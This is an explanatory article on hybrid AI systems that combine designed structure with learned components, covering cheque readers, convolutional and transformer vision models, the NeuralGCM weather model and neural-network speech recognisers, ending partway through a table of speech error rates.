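# Hybrid architectures that combine learned components with a designed overall structure

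## What is learned and what is designed in a hybrid system

In artificial intelligence, a hybrid architecture is a system whose parts learn from data within an overall structure that a designer chose beforehand. For example, engineers building a machine to read the amounts on bank cheques may decide that it will first find the amount, then split it into characters, then identify each character, and leave mainly the last step to be learned from examples. A program that calls a language model at fixed points is also a hybrid. The description partly fits brains too, with evolution in place of a designer, because genes determine much of the wiring and experience adjusts it.

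Hybrids lie between two extremes. A programmer can write every rule the system follows, or a single large network can start with as little structure as possible and learn the whole task from examples.

### Hand-written rules and trained networks

A program made of hand-written rules is *symbolic*, meaning it works on discrete, explicitly defined items such as words, digits or named objects. Its rules often have the form IF-THEN. A cheque reader might have the rule "IF a point comes before the last two digits, THEN those digits are cents". When no rule fits a case, the programmer writes another. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990) that this works well on small problems, but that as the rules accumulate, each new one becomes more likely to interact unexpectedly with the others.

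A *neural network* consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its connection's weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function f to the sum and sends the output to other units. The output is O = f(w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + …), where the I's are the incoming signals and the w's are the weights. The weights are the network's *parameters*, the numbers that training may change.

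*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the usual way to train such a system. Engineers collect a training set of inputs with their correct outputs, and choose a loss function, which measures how far the system's output is from the correct one. They compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly, then adjust every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many times. They then measure the error on a separate test set, because the system's success on examples it was trained on is of little interest.

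*Backpropagation* is the standard way to work out how much each weight in a multilayer network contributed to an error, which is not obvious because most of the weights are far from the output. It starts at the output and goes back layer by layer, using the chain rule to turn the error derivatives of one layer into those of the layer before it. Every step between a parameter and the final output must be differentiable (at least almost everywhere), so that a slight change in the input makes a slight, calculable change in the output. A designed component in a hybrid may not meet this requirement. A hand-written rule that outputs only yes or no, for example, blocks the calculation because a slight change in its input usually makes no difference to its output.

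A programmer can write one line of code that tells whether two binary digits differ. In *One AI or Many?*, the mathematician Seymour Papert (1988) discussed a small network that learned to do this from right-or-wrong feedback alone, after 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle. Papert thought it more useful to ask which tasks such a machine would learn faster or more slowly, and why, than to be impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

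In practice, no system is entirely learned or entirely designed. LeCun and colleagues observed that speech and handwriting vary too much for anyone to write an accurate recogniser entirely by hand, and that no learning technique succeeds without some prior knowledge of the task. Minsky likewise argued that even the layout of a network that looks neutral contains an assumption about which things count as similar.

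### Three questions about a machine that reads cheques

Calling a system a hybrid conveys little if nearly every working system mixes rules and learning. It is more informative to say what the designer fixed, what the system learns, and how the training signal reaches the learned parts.

*Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (1997) describes a cheque reader that Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio built at AT&T Labs. They fixed the order of its steps. An image-analysis routine proposes rectangles that may contain the amount. A segmenter cuts the ink in each rectangle into pieces and lists the ways of grouping them into characters. A recogniser gives every candidate character a penalty for each of 95 printable symbols and for a "junk" class that covers badly cut characters. A grammar of well-formed amounts then rules out impossible strings, and a search picks the permitted string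 with the lowest total penalty.

The learned part of the system is mostly the recogniser, a neural network with about 90,000 parameters. The rectangle finder and the segmenter also have adjustable parameters, which the engineers first set by hand.

The engineers first trained the recogniser alone on about 500,000 labelled images of single characters. They then put it into the full system and trained it again on cheque images, supplying only the correct amount. This second round of training works because the *interface* between components, the form in which one passes its output to the next, is a set of numerical penalties that differentiable functions compute. Training can therefore propagate an error in the final amount back through the search and the grammar to the recogniser's weights. Training on whole amounts also means that nobody has to label wrongly segmented characters, for example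 by deciding whether the right half of a handwritten 4 is a 1 or no character at all. The finished system read 50% of test cheques correctly, rejected 49% and misread 1%, which was good enough to justify its cost to a bank.

Engineers still answer the three questions differently for this task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares several designs for extracting the payee, amount, date and bank from cheques. In one, a commercial text reader turns the image into characters, and patterns written by the designers pick out the fields. The reader is learned, the patterns are fixed, and no training signal passes between them. Another design replaces the patterns with a language model. A third gives the image directly to a model that accepts both images and text, and the designers fix little beyond the output format, a record with four named fields.

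### Two meanings of "local"

Discussions of how the training signal travels often use the word "local", and it has two meanings that are easy to run together.

A learned component can specialise in one part of a problem. When a single network learns several different subtasks, weight changes that improve performance on one tend to worsen performance on another. To avoid this interference, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), used several small "expert" networks and a further network that selects which expert should handle each input. The experts are local because each has its own weights, decoupled from the others, and usually comes to handle a small region of the possible inputs. In a test on vowel sounds, different experts came to specialise in different pairs of easily confused vowels.

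"Local" can also describe the rule by which a single connection changes. A biological synapse, the junction between two neurons, can use only the chemical and electrical signals present there. In *A Theory of Local Learning*, Baldi and Sadowski (2015) illustrate the difficulty by enlarging everything a million times, which makes the synapse as big as a fist and puts the violin bow it should help control 1,000 miles away. They write a local rule as Δw = F(Oᵢ, Oⱼ, w), where the change in a weight depends on the activity of the receiving neuron Oᵢ, the activity of the sending neuron Oⱼ, and the weight w itself. The simplest Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, makes the change proportional to OᵢOⱼ, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

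Backpropagation uses a deceptively similar rule, which makes the change proportional to BᵢOⱼ, where Bᵢ is the error passed back to the receiving unit from the layers beyond it. Baldi and Sadowski point out that this rule counts as local only if Bᵢ is treated as available at the synapse, and they insist that modellers say explicitly whether they treat it that way. For real neurons the answer is unsettled. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) calls locality a "slippery concept", mainly because biologists do not know exactly which biochemical signals are available to a synapse.

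A system can be local in either sense without the other. Jacobs and colleagues trained specialised experts by gradient descent on an error measured at the output of the whole system, which does not restrict the information used to update each connection. John Hopfield's memory networks store patterns with Hebb's rule at every connection but have no specialised components. A hybrid may combine the two by using separate components that each learn by a synaptic rule.

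### How research divided into two schools

The extremes of hand-written rules and trained networks also became rival research programmes. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) traces the division to the early 1950s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to see computers as machines for manipulating symbols that could stand for anything. They later proposed the *physical symbol system hypothesis*, which holds that everything generally intelligent is such a system, and that a large enough one can be organised to be intelligent. Frank Rosenblatt expected intelligent behaviour to be hard to formalise, and built the *perceptron*, a simple network meant to learn its abilities through training. By 1956 Newell and Simon had a program that proved theorems in elementary logic, and Rosenblatt had a perceptron that learned to tell certain patterns apart.

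By 1970 researchers in symbolic AI controlled nearly all the money, students and journals. The immediate cause was *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Minsky and Papert proved that networks with one layer of adjustable connections need unreasonably large amounts of machinery for some tasks that sound simple, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece. The proofs did not cover networks with more layers, but the book left many readers with the impression that those were a dead end too. Dreyfus and Dreyfus think it was too early to judge either approach, since symbolic programs had a comparable weakness in that the number of combinations they had to search exploded as problems grew. Papert later admitted that "some hostility" and a concern about wasted funding lay behind the research, but noted that over half of the book reported things perceptrons could do. He thought a field that wanted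 a global judgment on every mechanism was bound to read the book as a complete rejection of perceptrons.

The division is visible in citation patterns. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) mapped how often publications mentioning artificial intelligence cite authors together. The 100 most cited authors fell into two clusters, one symbolic and one *connectionist*, the usual name for research on systems that store knowledge in the weights of networks.

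### Minsky's case for larger architectures

In his 1990 essay, which *AI Magazine* reprinted in 1991, Minsky rejects the choice between the two schools and sharply criticizes both. His position was notable because he had co-written *Perceptrons*.

He objects that symbolic systems are inflexible in how they retrieve knowledge and reason with it. A logical rule applies only to cases that match its conditions exactly, so it doesn't cover near misses or analogies. But a problem-solver facing a new problem has to find old knowledge that is merely similar, and similarity depends on the goal. Two armchairs of the same shape, one much heavier than the other, are alike for someone who wants to sit down but quite different for someone who has to carry them.

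Connectionist systems handle similarity better, but Minsky thought their architectures were inflexible. In a uniform, densely connected network, two demanding jobs compete for the same units, so the network can hardly do both at once. Without a separate short-term memory, it cannot put a problem aside, work on part of it, and return to where it was. Minsky considered opacity the most serious fault because other parts of a system cannot access knowledge spread over thousands of weights. He expected opacity to hamper learning too, because it makes *credit assignment*, working out which part contributed to a success, harder as problems become more complex.

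He proposed a larger architecture that manages several kinds of representation at once and switches to another when one gets stuck. The managing parts would work from summaries of what the specialised parts do, since they could not handle all the details. Most of the components would be learning machines. The designer would specify what each should learn and which components should reward which others, so the design would have to settle how the training signal travels. But the essay reports no working system, and it relies on mechanisms from Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* that were largely conjectures about how minds might be organised.

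Minsky suspected that few people had tried to build hybrid systems because both schools wanted to explain intelligence the way physics explains matter, with as few assumptions as possible. He thought biology was a better model, because a brain is made of thousands of specialised subsystems that accumulated through evolution. Two years earlier, Papert had similarly criticised both schools for looking for one universal mechanism. He argued that even if they found it, it would not explain the differences between kinds of thinking, just as the origin of life does not explain a tiger's stripes.

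This diagnosis seems to fit theorists of the mind better than it fits engineers. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues described mixtures of learning and hand-crafted algorithms as the normal way to build a recognition system. They objected on practical grounds that tuning each module separately, assembling the whole and then adjusting it by hand was tedious and almost certainly gave worse results than training everything together.

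The opposing hope is that a single principle will be enough. Minsky described it as the wish for "one single, huge net" that learns everything by itself. He granted that evolution had produced brains through one great search, but thought a search that took a billion years was no guide for engineers. Some researchers kept the hope despite his objection. According to an essay in Noema, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton ended their 2015 overview of deep learning with a call to replace rule-based symbol manipulation with operations on large vectors (long lists of numbers). Richard Sutton made a historical argument for the same hope in his "bitter lesson", which says that general methods that exploit growing computing power overtake built-in human knowledge.

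Minsky also expected uniform networks to start failing eventually as problems grew larger, although he allowed that this might happen only at scales too large to matter. In one of his examples, a network that can recognise an isolated pattern may miss it among others, and he expected that fixing this would require extra architecture. The segmenter in the AT&T cheque reader is an example of such architecture.

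Later results in handwriting recognition count against his view. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* reports that Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro transcribes handwritten documents at a level previously reserved for expert human typists. The follow-up, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, gives its word error rate as 4.42%, compared with roughly 20% for the best purpose-built programs without extra training on the material. Its character error rate is 1.67%, while professional human services guarantee 1% on legible text. However, the same testers had found earlier that they could cut errors significantly by adding a small piece of fixed design around the learned models, a two-step routine in which a second model corrects the first model's transcription using the original image.

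## One learned function repeated across space: vision networks and weather models

The character recogniser in the AT&T cheque reader was itself a small hybrid. It was a *convolutional network*, which applies the same small learned function at every position in an image. Training sets the function's weights, but the designers fix where it applies and which positions can influence each other. This is about the purest form a hybrid can take. NeuralGCM, Google's model of the atmosphere, has much the same form, but it applies its learned function to columns of air instead of patches of an image.

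### Fukushima's neocognitron

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network that recognises a shape wherever it appears. An earlier version had treated the same pattern in two positions as two different patterns. To fix this, Fukushima drew on the work of the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had proposed that the visual cortex works in stages. In their scheme, simple cells respond to a feature, such as a line at a certain angle, in one exact spot, and complex cells respond to it anywhere in a small area.

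The neocognitron follows this model by alternating two kinds of layer, S-layers and C-layers. Each cell in an S-layer detects a feature in a 5 by 5 patch of the layer below. Each cell in a C-layer takes input from a group of S-cells that detect the same feature at neighbouring positions, and responds strongly if at least one of them does. A small shift of the pattern therefore barely changes the C-cell's output. The simulated network had three such pairs of layers above an input of 16 by 16 cells. The grids shrank from layer to layer, until each of the 24 cells in the last layer received information from the whole image.

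S-cells that detect the same feature form a "plane", and all cells in a plane use the same input weights, each at its own position. The first S-layer has 24 planes of 256 cells. Its roughly 150,000 excitatory input connections have only 600 different weights because of this sharing, 25 for each plane. The connections from S-cells to C-cells never change.

The network learns without labels and without an error signal. Whenever a pattern appears, S-cells from different planes that cover about the same spot compete, and the one with the strongest response becomes a candidate. If a plane has several candidates, only the strongest becomes its "representative". The representative's excitatory weights then grow by

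Δa(v) = q · c(v) · u(v),

where u(v) is the activity of the sending cell at offset v, c(v) is a fixed factor that falls with distance from the centre, and q sets the speed of learning. Every other cell in the plane makes the same change. Since a plane that already responds best to a feature tends to win again when the feature returns, different planes come to specialise in different features.

The representative cell changes its weights using only signals available at the connection, much like Hebb's rule. Copying that change across the plane takes more than local signals, because distant cells would have to receive the new weights. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses organise themselves this way, or by what mechanism. The paper's only support is indirect. When a fish or amphibian loses half of the brain region that receives the optic nerve, the regrowing nerve fits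 an orderly, compressed map of the whole retina onto the remaining half.

Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, in random positions. Afterwards each digit activated only one cell in the last layer, even when it was shifted or moderately distorted. The network also learned to separate X, Y, T and Z, which share several strokes. It could learn all ten digits, but this was much harder, and small changes to its settings or to how the patterns were presented had a critical effect on the result. Fukushima attributed this difficulty to the small number of planes, but could not test more planes because the computer lacked the memory. The learning rule may have been part of the problem too, since it strengthens whatever features win the competition, whether or not they help distinguish the digits.

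### Convolution and weight sharing

Yann LeCun and colleagues also used shared weights, but trained them by backpropagation instead of competition. In 1989 they applied such a network to handwritten zip codes. Its basic operation is *convolution*. For an image x and a 3 by 3 filter of weights w, the output at row i and column j is

y(i, j) = f( b + Σₘ Σₙ w(m, n) · x(i + m, j + n) ),

where m and n each take the values −1, 0 and 1, b is an adjustable constant and f is a fixed function. The nine weights are the same for every i and j.

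Local connections and shared filters greatly reduce the number of weights a layer needs. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, so a fully connected layer that outputs an image of the same size needs 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. If each output depends only on a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, the number falls to 784 × 9 = 7,056 (counting a border of blank pixels around the image). If all positions also share one filter, the layer needs only 9. Practical layers use dozens of filters or more to detect different features, but the number of weights still doesn't depend on the size of the image.

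Sharing also changes how the network learns. The derivative of the loss L with respect to one shared weight is a sum over all positions,

∂L/∂w(m, n) = Σᵢ Σⱼ δ(i, j) · x(i + m, j + n),

where δ(i, j) is the error derivative that backpropagation delivers to position (i, j). A single image thus gives the nine weights 784 places to learn from, whereas the neocognitron learned from one winner per plane. And since the error comes from the final answer, the filters adapt towards features that help with the classification.

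Repeating one learned function across an image requires the designer to assume that a feature worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere, and that nearby pixels are related. Distant parts of the image can interact only through many layers. Each 3 by 3 layer extends the area an output depends on by one pixel in every direction, so one output needs 14 layers to depend on both edges of a 28-pixel image, unless other layers shrink the grid in between.

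### Vision transformers and the amount of training data

Convolutional networks still dominated computer vision when *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tested a design with much less built-in knowledge of images. This design, the *vision transformer*, adapts the transformer, the standard network for language. It cuts an image into patches, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector with a learned linear map, and adds a learned vector for the patch's position. Its layers then alternate two operations.

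The first operation is *self-attention*, which mixes information between patches. The network computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ from each patch i. The output for patch i is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, a weighted sum of the values of all patches. The weights Aᵢⱼ come from the products qᵢ·kⱼ, scaled and normalised to sum to 1. The coupling between patches therefore depends on the image's content instead of being fixed, and even the first layer can connect opposite corners. The second operation is a small network that processes each patch separately with the same weights, so the vision transformer still repeats a local function across the image.

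Before training, the position vectors contained no information about which patches were neighbours. After training, nearby patches had similar position vectors, and in parts of the early layers each patch attended mostly to the patches around it. The transformer had learned from data some of the spatial structure that is built into a convolutional network.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes on three datasets, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that each model classified correctly.

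| Dataset for the first training | Images | Base (86M parameters) | Large (307M) | Huge (632M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.91 | 76.53 | – |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 83.97 | 85.15 | 85.13 |
| JFT-300M (internal to Google) | 303 million | 84.15 | 87.12 | 88.04 |

When trained on 1.3 million images, the transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets (a common type of convolutional network) of comparable size, but they scored higher when trained on 303 million. The best transformer, with some extra refinements, reached 88.55%, compared with 87.54% for a large ResNet trained on the same images, and took about a quarter of the computation to train. Placing a ResNet in front of the transformer helped small models, but a large one scored 87.12% with or without it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

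Later results suggest that this claim was too strong. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and reached 88.56% accuracy, matching the best vision transformer, which had been trained on a dataset 23 times larger. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised the convolutional network and found that it performed as well as or better than Swin transformers of similar size after training on ImageNet-21k. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested the claim on JFT-4B, a very large labelled dataset, where it should have been strongest. Their convolutional networks matched the reported results of vision transformers trained with comparable amounts of compute, and the best reached 90.4%. At least on this task, then, built-in locality was not a handicap even with large amounts of data. The 2020 result was probably due in part to the particular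 ResNets used in the comparison.

Transformers have nevertheless become the usual choice for large general-purpose image models. *DINOv3* (2025) presents one with about 7 billion parameters that learns from images without labels, and all the other models in its ImageNet comparison are transformers too. Their margin over convolutional models is small where a direct comparison exists. On COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in photographs, a detector built on DINOv3 scored 66.1 and InternImage-G, a convolutional system, scored 65.3. The two systems also differ in many ways besides architecture.

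Each design has been used to train the other. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how DeiT, an early transformer designed to need less data, was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network. The DINOv3 team trained small convolutional networks to imitate its transformer.

Built-in locality still seems to help when data are limited. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compared convolutional and transformer versions of one object detector, each with about 95 million parameters, on satellite images. The convolutional version led by 11 percentage points on a standard measure of precision on one dataset, and by less on a larger one. But prior training on other images can make up for a small dataset. In *SpiderNets* (2025), which used a few hundred labelled images to predict people's fear from pictures, pre-trained transformers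 needed fewer examples than convolutional networks to approach their best performance.

Comparisons with the brain give a similar result. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) cites a controlled 2024 study in which the two designs, trained alike, predicted activity in the human visual system about equally well. The training images and objective mattered more than the architecture.

### Known equations with a learned term

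The coupling in a convolutional network is a designer's guess about images. For many physical systems, scientists know the coupling much more exactly, and only some part of the process resists calculation. A hybrid model can then take the form

dX/dt = F(X) + G(X; w),

where X is the state of the system, F contains the known equations, and G is a learned function with weights w.

Chemical engineers began to build such models in the early 1990s for bioreactors, tanks in which microbes grow on a nutrient. Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the bioreactor as their standard example. For a tank with a steady inflow of sugar solution, simple versions of the equations are

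dB/dt = μB − DB

dS/dt = D(S₀ − S) − μB/Y.

B is the concentration of cells, S is the concentration of sugar in the tank, and S₀ is the concentration of sugar in the inflow. D is the rate at which the inflow replaces the tank's contents, and Y is the amount of cells that one unit of sugar yields. The growth rate μ depends on sugar and temperature in ways that engineers can't derive from first principles, so a network learns it from measurements. The terms with D make up F, and the terms with μ make up G.

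This is a *serial* design, because the learned quantity enters the known equations. New cells use up sugar in the right proportion for any value of μ, so a bad estimate from the network makes the simulated culture grow too fast or too slowly but can't create matter. In a *parallel* design, a network adds a correction to the prediction of a complete conventional model. This is easier to attach to an existing simulator, but the design doesn't prevent the correction from violating the balance.

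Both designs depend on F being right. If the microbes started to turn sugar into a by-product that the equations omit, training would distort μ to compensate. The learned part is also unreliable outside the range of the measurements, so some designs include rules that restrict it there. Samadi and Schuppert point out that hybrid models often have no principled way to represent uncertainty about their equations.

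### How NeuralGCM works

A well-stirred tank is a single place. The atmosphere consists of many places coupled by the wind, and conventional weather and climate models divide it into a grid. They solve the equations of fluid motion between grid cells and use approximate formulas for anything smaller than a cell, such as clouds. Scientists tune these formulas largely by hand. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, kept the equations and replaced the formulas with a neural network. NeuralGCM makes a forecast as follows:

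1. An encoder converts weather data into the variables and height levels that the model uses, by interpolation with a learned correction. The data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European forecasting centre ECMWF.
2. The *dynamical core*, a conventional equation solver, calculates how quickly wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change because of large-scale flow, gravity and the Earth's rotation. This is F.
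3. A neural network takes one vertical column of air at a time and estimates the effects of clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion in that column. This is G. Its weights are the same for every column, of which there are 32,768 on a grid with 1.4° spacing.
4. A solver adds the two sets of rates and moves the atmosphere forward by a short step. To save computation, it typically keeps the network's rates constant for 30 minutes of simulated time.
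5. The model repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the forecast time, and a decoder converts the result back.

The network also receives the incoming sunlight, sea surface temperature and sea ice cover. The horizontal gradients of the main variables give it a little information about neighbouring columns, but only the dynamical core moves air, heat and water between columns.

In earlier hybrids of this kind, researchers trained the network separately and then inserted it into an existing model. The training did not include the effects of the network's own errors, and the combined model could become unstable or drift. Kochkov and colleagues instead wrote a differentiable dynamical core, so they could train the network inside the complete model. They ran a forecast, compared it with ERA5 and passed the error back through hundreds of simulation steps. They gradually lengthened the forecasts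 from six hours to as much as five days. The gradual increase was critical because the untrained model was useless over longer periods.

### Forecast errors over days

Fully learned models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather predict the whole atmosphere from past data, without the equations. This takes far less design work. GraphCast has 5,417 lines of code, while FV3, a conventional American atmospheric model, has 376,578.

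Kochkov and colleagues compared the models on 732 forecasts for 2020, a year none of the learned models had trained on. Over the first one to three days, GraphCast and the highest-resolution version of NeuralGCM had the smallest errors. Small differences in the starting conditions then grow until a single forecast is unreliable, so forecasters run an *ensemble* of slightly different simulations. NeuralGCM's ensemble had smaller errors than ECMWF's conventional ensemble for almost all variables and forecast lengths up to 15 days, while using a grid eight times coarser.

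The fixed equations also seem to have helped with realism. A model trained to minimise its average error tends to blur its forecast when the outcome is uncertain. NeuralGCM's forecasts were sharper than those of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, though still blurrier than ECMWF's. GraphCast's errors grew as the forecast dates moved further beyond its training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend over five years.

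These scores date from 2023. Developers have since built fully learned models that also produce ensembles, so the scores don't show which design forecasts best today. The newest evaluations test whether the models can simulate a climate, which is harder.

### Long simulations and warmer oceans

Training on forecasts of a few days does not guarantee that a simulation will remain stable for decades. When Kochkov and colleagues ran NeuralGCM for two years from 37 starting dates, 35 runs finished. Over 40 years, on a coarser grid, 22 of 37 finished. Given the historical sea temperatures, those 22 reproduced the observed global warming well. Later users have dealt with the instability by adding more prescribed structure. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) and Chen, Leung and colleagues' *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere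 Model* (2026) both describe runs with the global average surface pressure held fixed.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models, including two versions of NeuralGCM, with a conventional model, CM4. The AI models received observed sea temperatures for 1979 to 2024, and CM4 received them for 1979 to 2014. Most of the AI models matched the average climate in ERA5 more closely than CM4 did, as expected, since they had trained on ERA5 and CM4 had not. The AI models differed more from one another on the warming of 2015 to 2024, which was outside the training period for most of them. NeuralGCM and three fully learned models followed this warming fairly well, and three other learned models fell short. The rules put at least one of those three, ACE2.1, at a disadvantage because they excluded carbon dioxide levels as an input. A similar version had captured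 the historical warming when it received them.

Henn and colleagues also raised all sea temperatures by 2 and by 4 degrees. No observations exist for such a world, but conventional physics predicts that the air over the sea should warm about as much as the water, and that the land should warm more. The high-resolution version of NeuralGCM came close to this. Two of the learned models warmed the land no more than the sea, and three, including ACE2.1, implausibly cooled it.

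DLESyM, a fully learned model, did about as well as NeuralGCM, so the fixed equations do not appear to be necessary for a plausible response at the surface. DLESyM may have had an advantage because it fills in artificial "sea" temperatures over land, and the experiment raised those too. However, Henn and colleagues found that differences in how the models treat land did not explain the overall pattern. The other learned models failed, which suggests that training on past weather is not enough to ensure a plausible response.

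Chen and colleagues examined a different version of NeuralGCM in more detail and found clearer problems. In conventional models, the air near the surface warms by 1.05 degrees for each degree of sea warming. In 36-year simulations, NeuralGCM gave 0.97 when the sea was 2 degrees warmer but only 0.75 when it was 4 degrees warmer. Chen and colleagues call its global response comparable to that of conventional models, which seems generous for the 4-degree case, where the air warms by about 3 degrees instead of 4.2. They attribute the shortfall to NeuralGCM's lack of land feedbacks. The southern jet stream also moved towards the equator in NeuralGCM, whereas it moves towards the pole in conventional models.

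The largest errors were high in the atmosphere, where NeuralGCM cooled the air over the tropics far too much. The probable cause is a correlation in the training data. In recent decades the surface has warmed while the lower stratosphere has cooled, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss. NeuralGCM has no input for either gas, so its network could learn only that warm seas go with a cold stratosphere. The dynamical core can't correct this because the designers left heating and cooling by radiation to the network.

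## Fixed pipelines with learned stages: speech recognition, cheque reading and driving

In a pipeline, the designer fixes the stages and their order, and most of the stages learn from data. The designer also decides what each stage passes to the next, which may be only its best guess or many possibilities with a score for each. This choice affects how errors spread and whether engineers can train the stages together.

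Speech recognisers were pipelines for decades. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, divide the classical design into four parts. Feature extraction turns the sound into short lists of numbers called frames, typically 100 per second. An acoustic model scores how well the frames fit each speech sound. A language model scores how likely a sequence of words is, regardless of the audio. A search then combines the scores to find the best sentence.

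### A neural network inside a hidden Markov model

The classical acoustic model is a *hidden Markov model* (HMM). It represents speech as the output of a machine that moves through a series of states and emits one frame at each step. The recogniser receives only the frames, so it has to infer the states. The model needs the transition probability of moving from one state to another and the emission probability p(x|q) that state q produces frame x.

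Designers build sentences out of these states. Each speech sound, or phone, has one or more states, a pronunciation dictionary joins phones into words, and a grammar joins words into sentences. Bourlard and Morgan, in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, give a model of "the cat" in which the "c" has two states, one for the closure and one for the burst of air. The burst of the final "t" is optional because speakers often leave it out. The model assumes that the sound stays constant within each state and changes abruptly between states. They admit this is "clearly wrong" for natural speech but accept it because it permits efficient algorithms.

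To compare candidate sentences, the recogniser uses Bayes' rule,

P(M|X) = p(X|M) · P(M) / p(X),

where X is the audio and M is the model of one candidate sentence. The acoustic model supplies p(X|M) and the language model supplies P(M). Engineers can therefore train the first on recordings and the second on large amounts of plain text.

Most systems estimated the emission probabilities with *Gaussian mixtures*, which are weighted sums of bell curves. Around 1990, Bourlard and Morgan replaced the mixtures with a neural network. It read nine neighbouring frames and gave a probability for each of 61 phones. But a network trained to classify sounds estimates P(q|x), the probability of the sound given the audio, and the HMM needs the reverse. Bayes' rule again supplies the conversion:

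P(q|x) / P(q) = p(x|q) / p(x).

The recogniser divides each network output by P(q), the share of training frames labelled q. The remaining factor p(x) is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which state scores highest.

Suppose sound A makes up 80% of the training frames and sound B 20%. For one frame, the network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. The scaled scores are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for A and 0.4/0.2 = 2.0 for B, so B scores higher despite being rarer. The frame made B twice as likely as before and A less likely.

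This division prevents double counting. The dictionary and the language model already imply how often each sound occurs, and their frequencies may differ from those in the training recordings. Bourlard and Morgan warn that skipping the division can make recognition significantly worse. Hinton, Deng and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012) that the division made little difference on some tasks but could matter when one label dominated, as silence often does.

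The network also needs a label for every frame, and hand-labelling large collections of speech is impractical. Bourlard and Morgan trained a first network on a small hand-labelled collection. They then used it to align other recordings with their transcripts, retrained it on the resulting labels, and repeated the process.

Compared with the mixtures, the network needed fewer assumptions about the statistics of speech and could learn how neighbouring frames are related. In one European evaluation, a hybrid from Cambridge University did slightly better than the other leading European systems while using about a tenth of the computation. But Bourlard and Morgan acknowledged that the best systems without a network were still ahead on some tasks with a lot of training data.

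### A Viterbi search in three steps

A frame covers about a hundredth of a second, so the highest-scoring state in a single frame is of little use by itself. The recogniser needs the best sequence of states, and K states over N frames allow up to Kᴺ sequences. The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the best one in roughly N × K² steps. The best sequence ending in a given state must extend the best sequence ending in some state in the previous frame, so the algorithm needs to keep only one sequence for each state.

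In the example, the state stays the same from one frame to the next with probability 0.8 and changes with probability 0.2. Both states are equally likely at the start, so the starting probability can be left out. The frame described above is the second in the sequence.

| Frame | Network output (A, B) | Scaled score (A, B) | Best path ending in A | Best path ending in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88, 0.12 | 1.1, 0.6 | A: 1.10 | B: 0.60 |
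| 2 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.75, 2.0 | AA: 0.66 | BB: 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.12 | 1.1, 0.6 | AAA: 0.58 | BBB: 0.46 |

To fill in the last cell of the second row, the algorithm compares two ways of reaching B. Coming from A gives 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.22, and coming from B gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. It keeps the larger number, multiplies it by the frame's score of 2.0 to get 0.96, and records that this path came from B.

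BB has the highest score after two frames, but AAA has the highest after three. The algorithm follows its records back from the end and assigns the middle frame to A, although B had the higher score in that frame. The sequence ABA, which takes the higher-scoring option in each frame, scores only 0.10 because it contains two unlikely changes. This shows how the fixed search can correct an isolated mistake by the learned stage, which would be much harder if the network passed on only the higher-scoring option for each frame.

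Practical systems usually add negative logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The best sequence is then the path with the lowest total cost.

### Deep networks in the same pipeline

The early hybrids used networks with a single hidden layer, which didn't outperform Gaussian mixtures by enough to replace them. By 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had used much deeper networks for the same stage and kept most of the surrounding pipeline. Hinton and colleagues reported these error rates for systems trained on the same recordings. The rates are percentages of words, except for Bing, where they are percentages of sentences.

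| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 |

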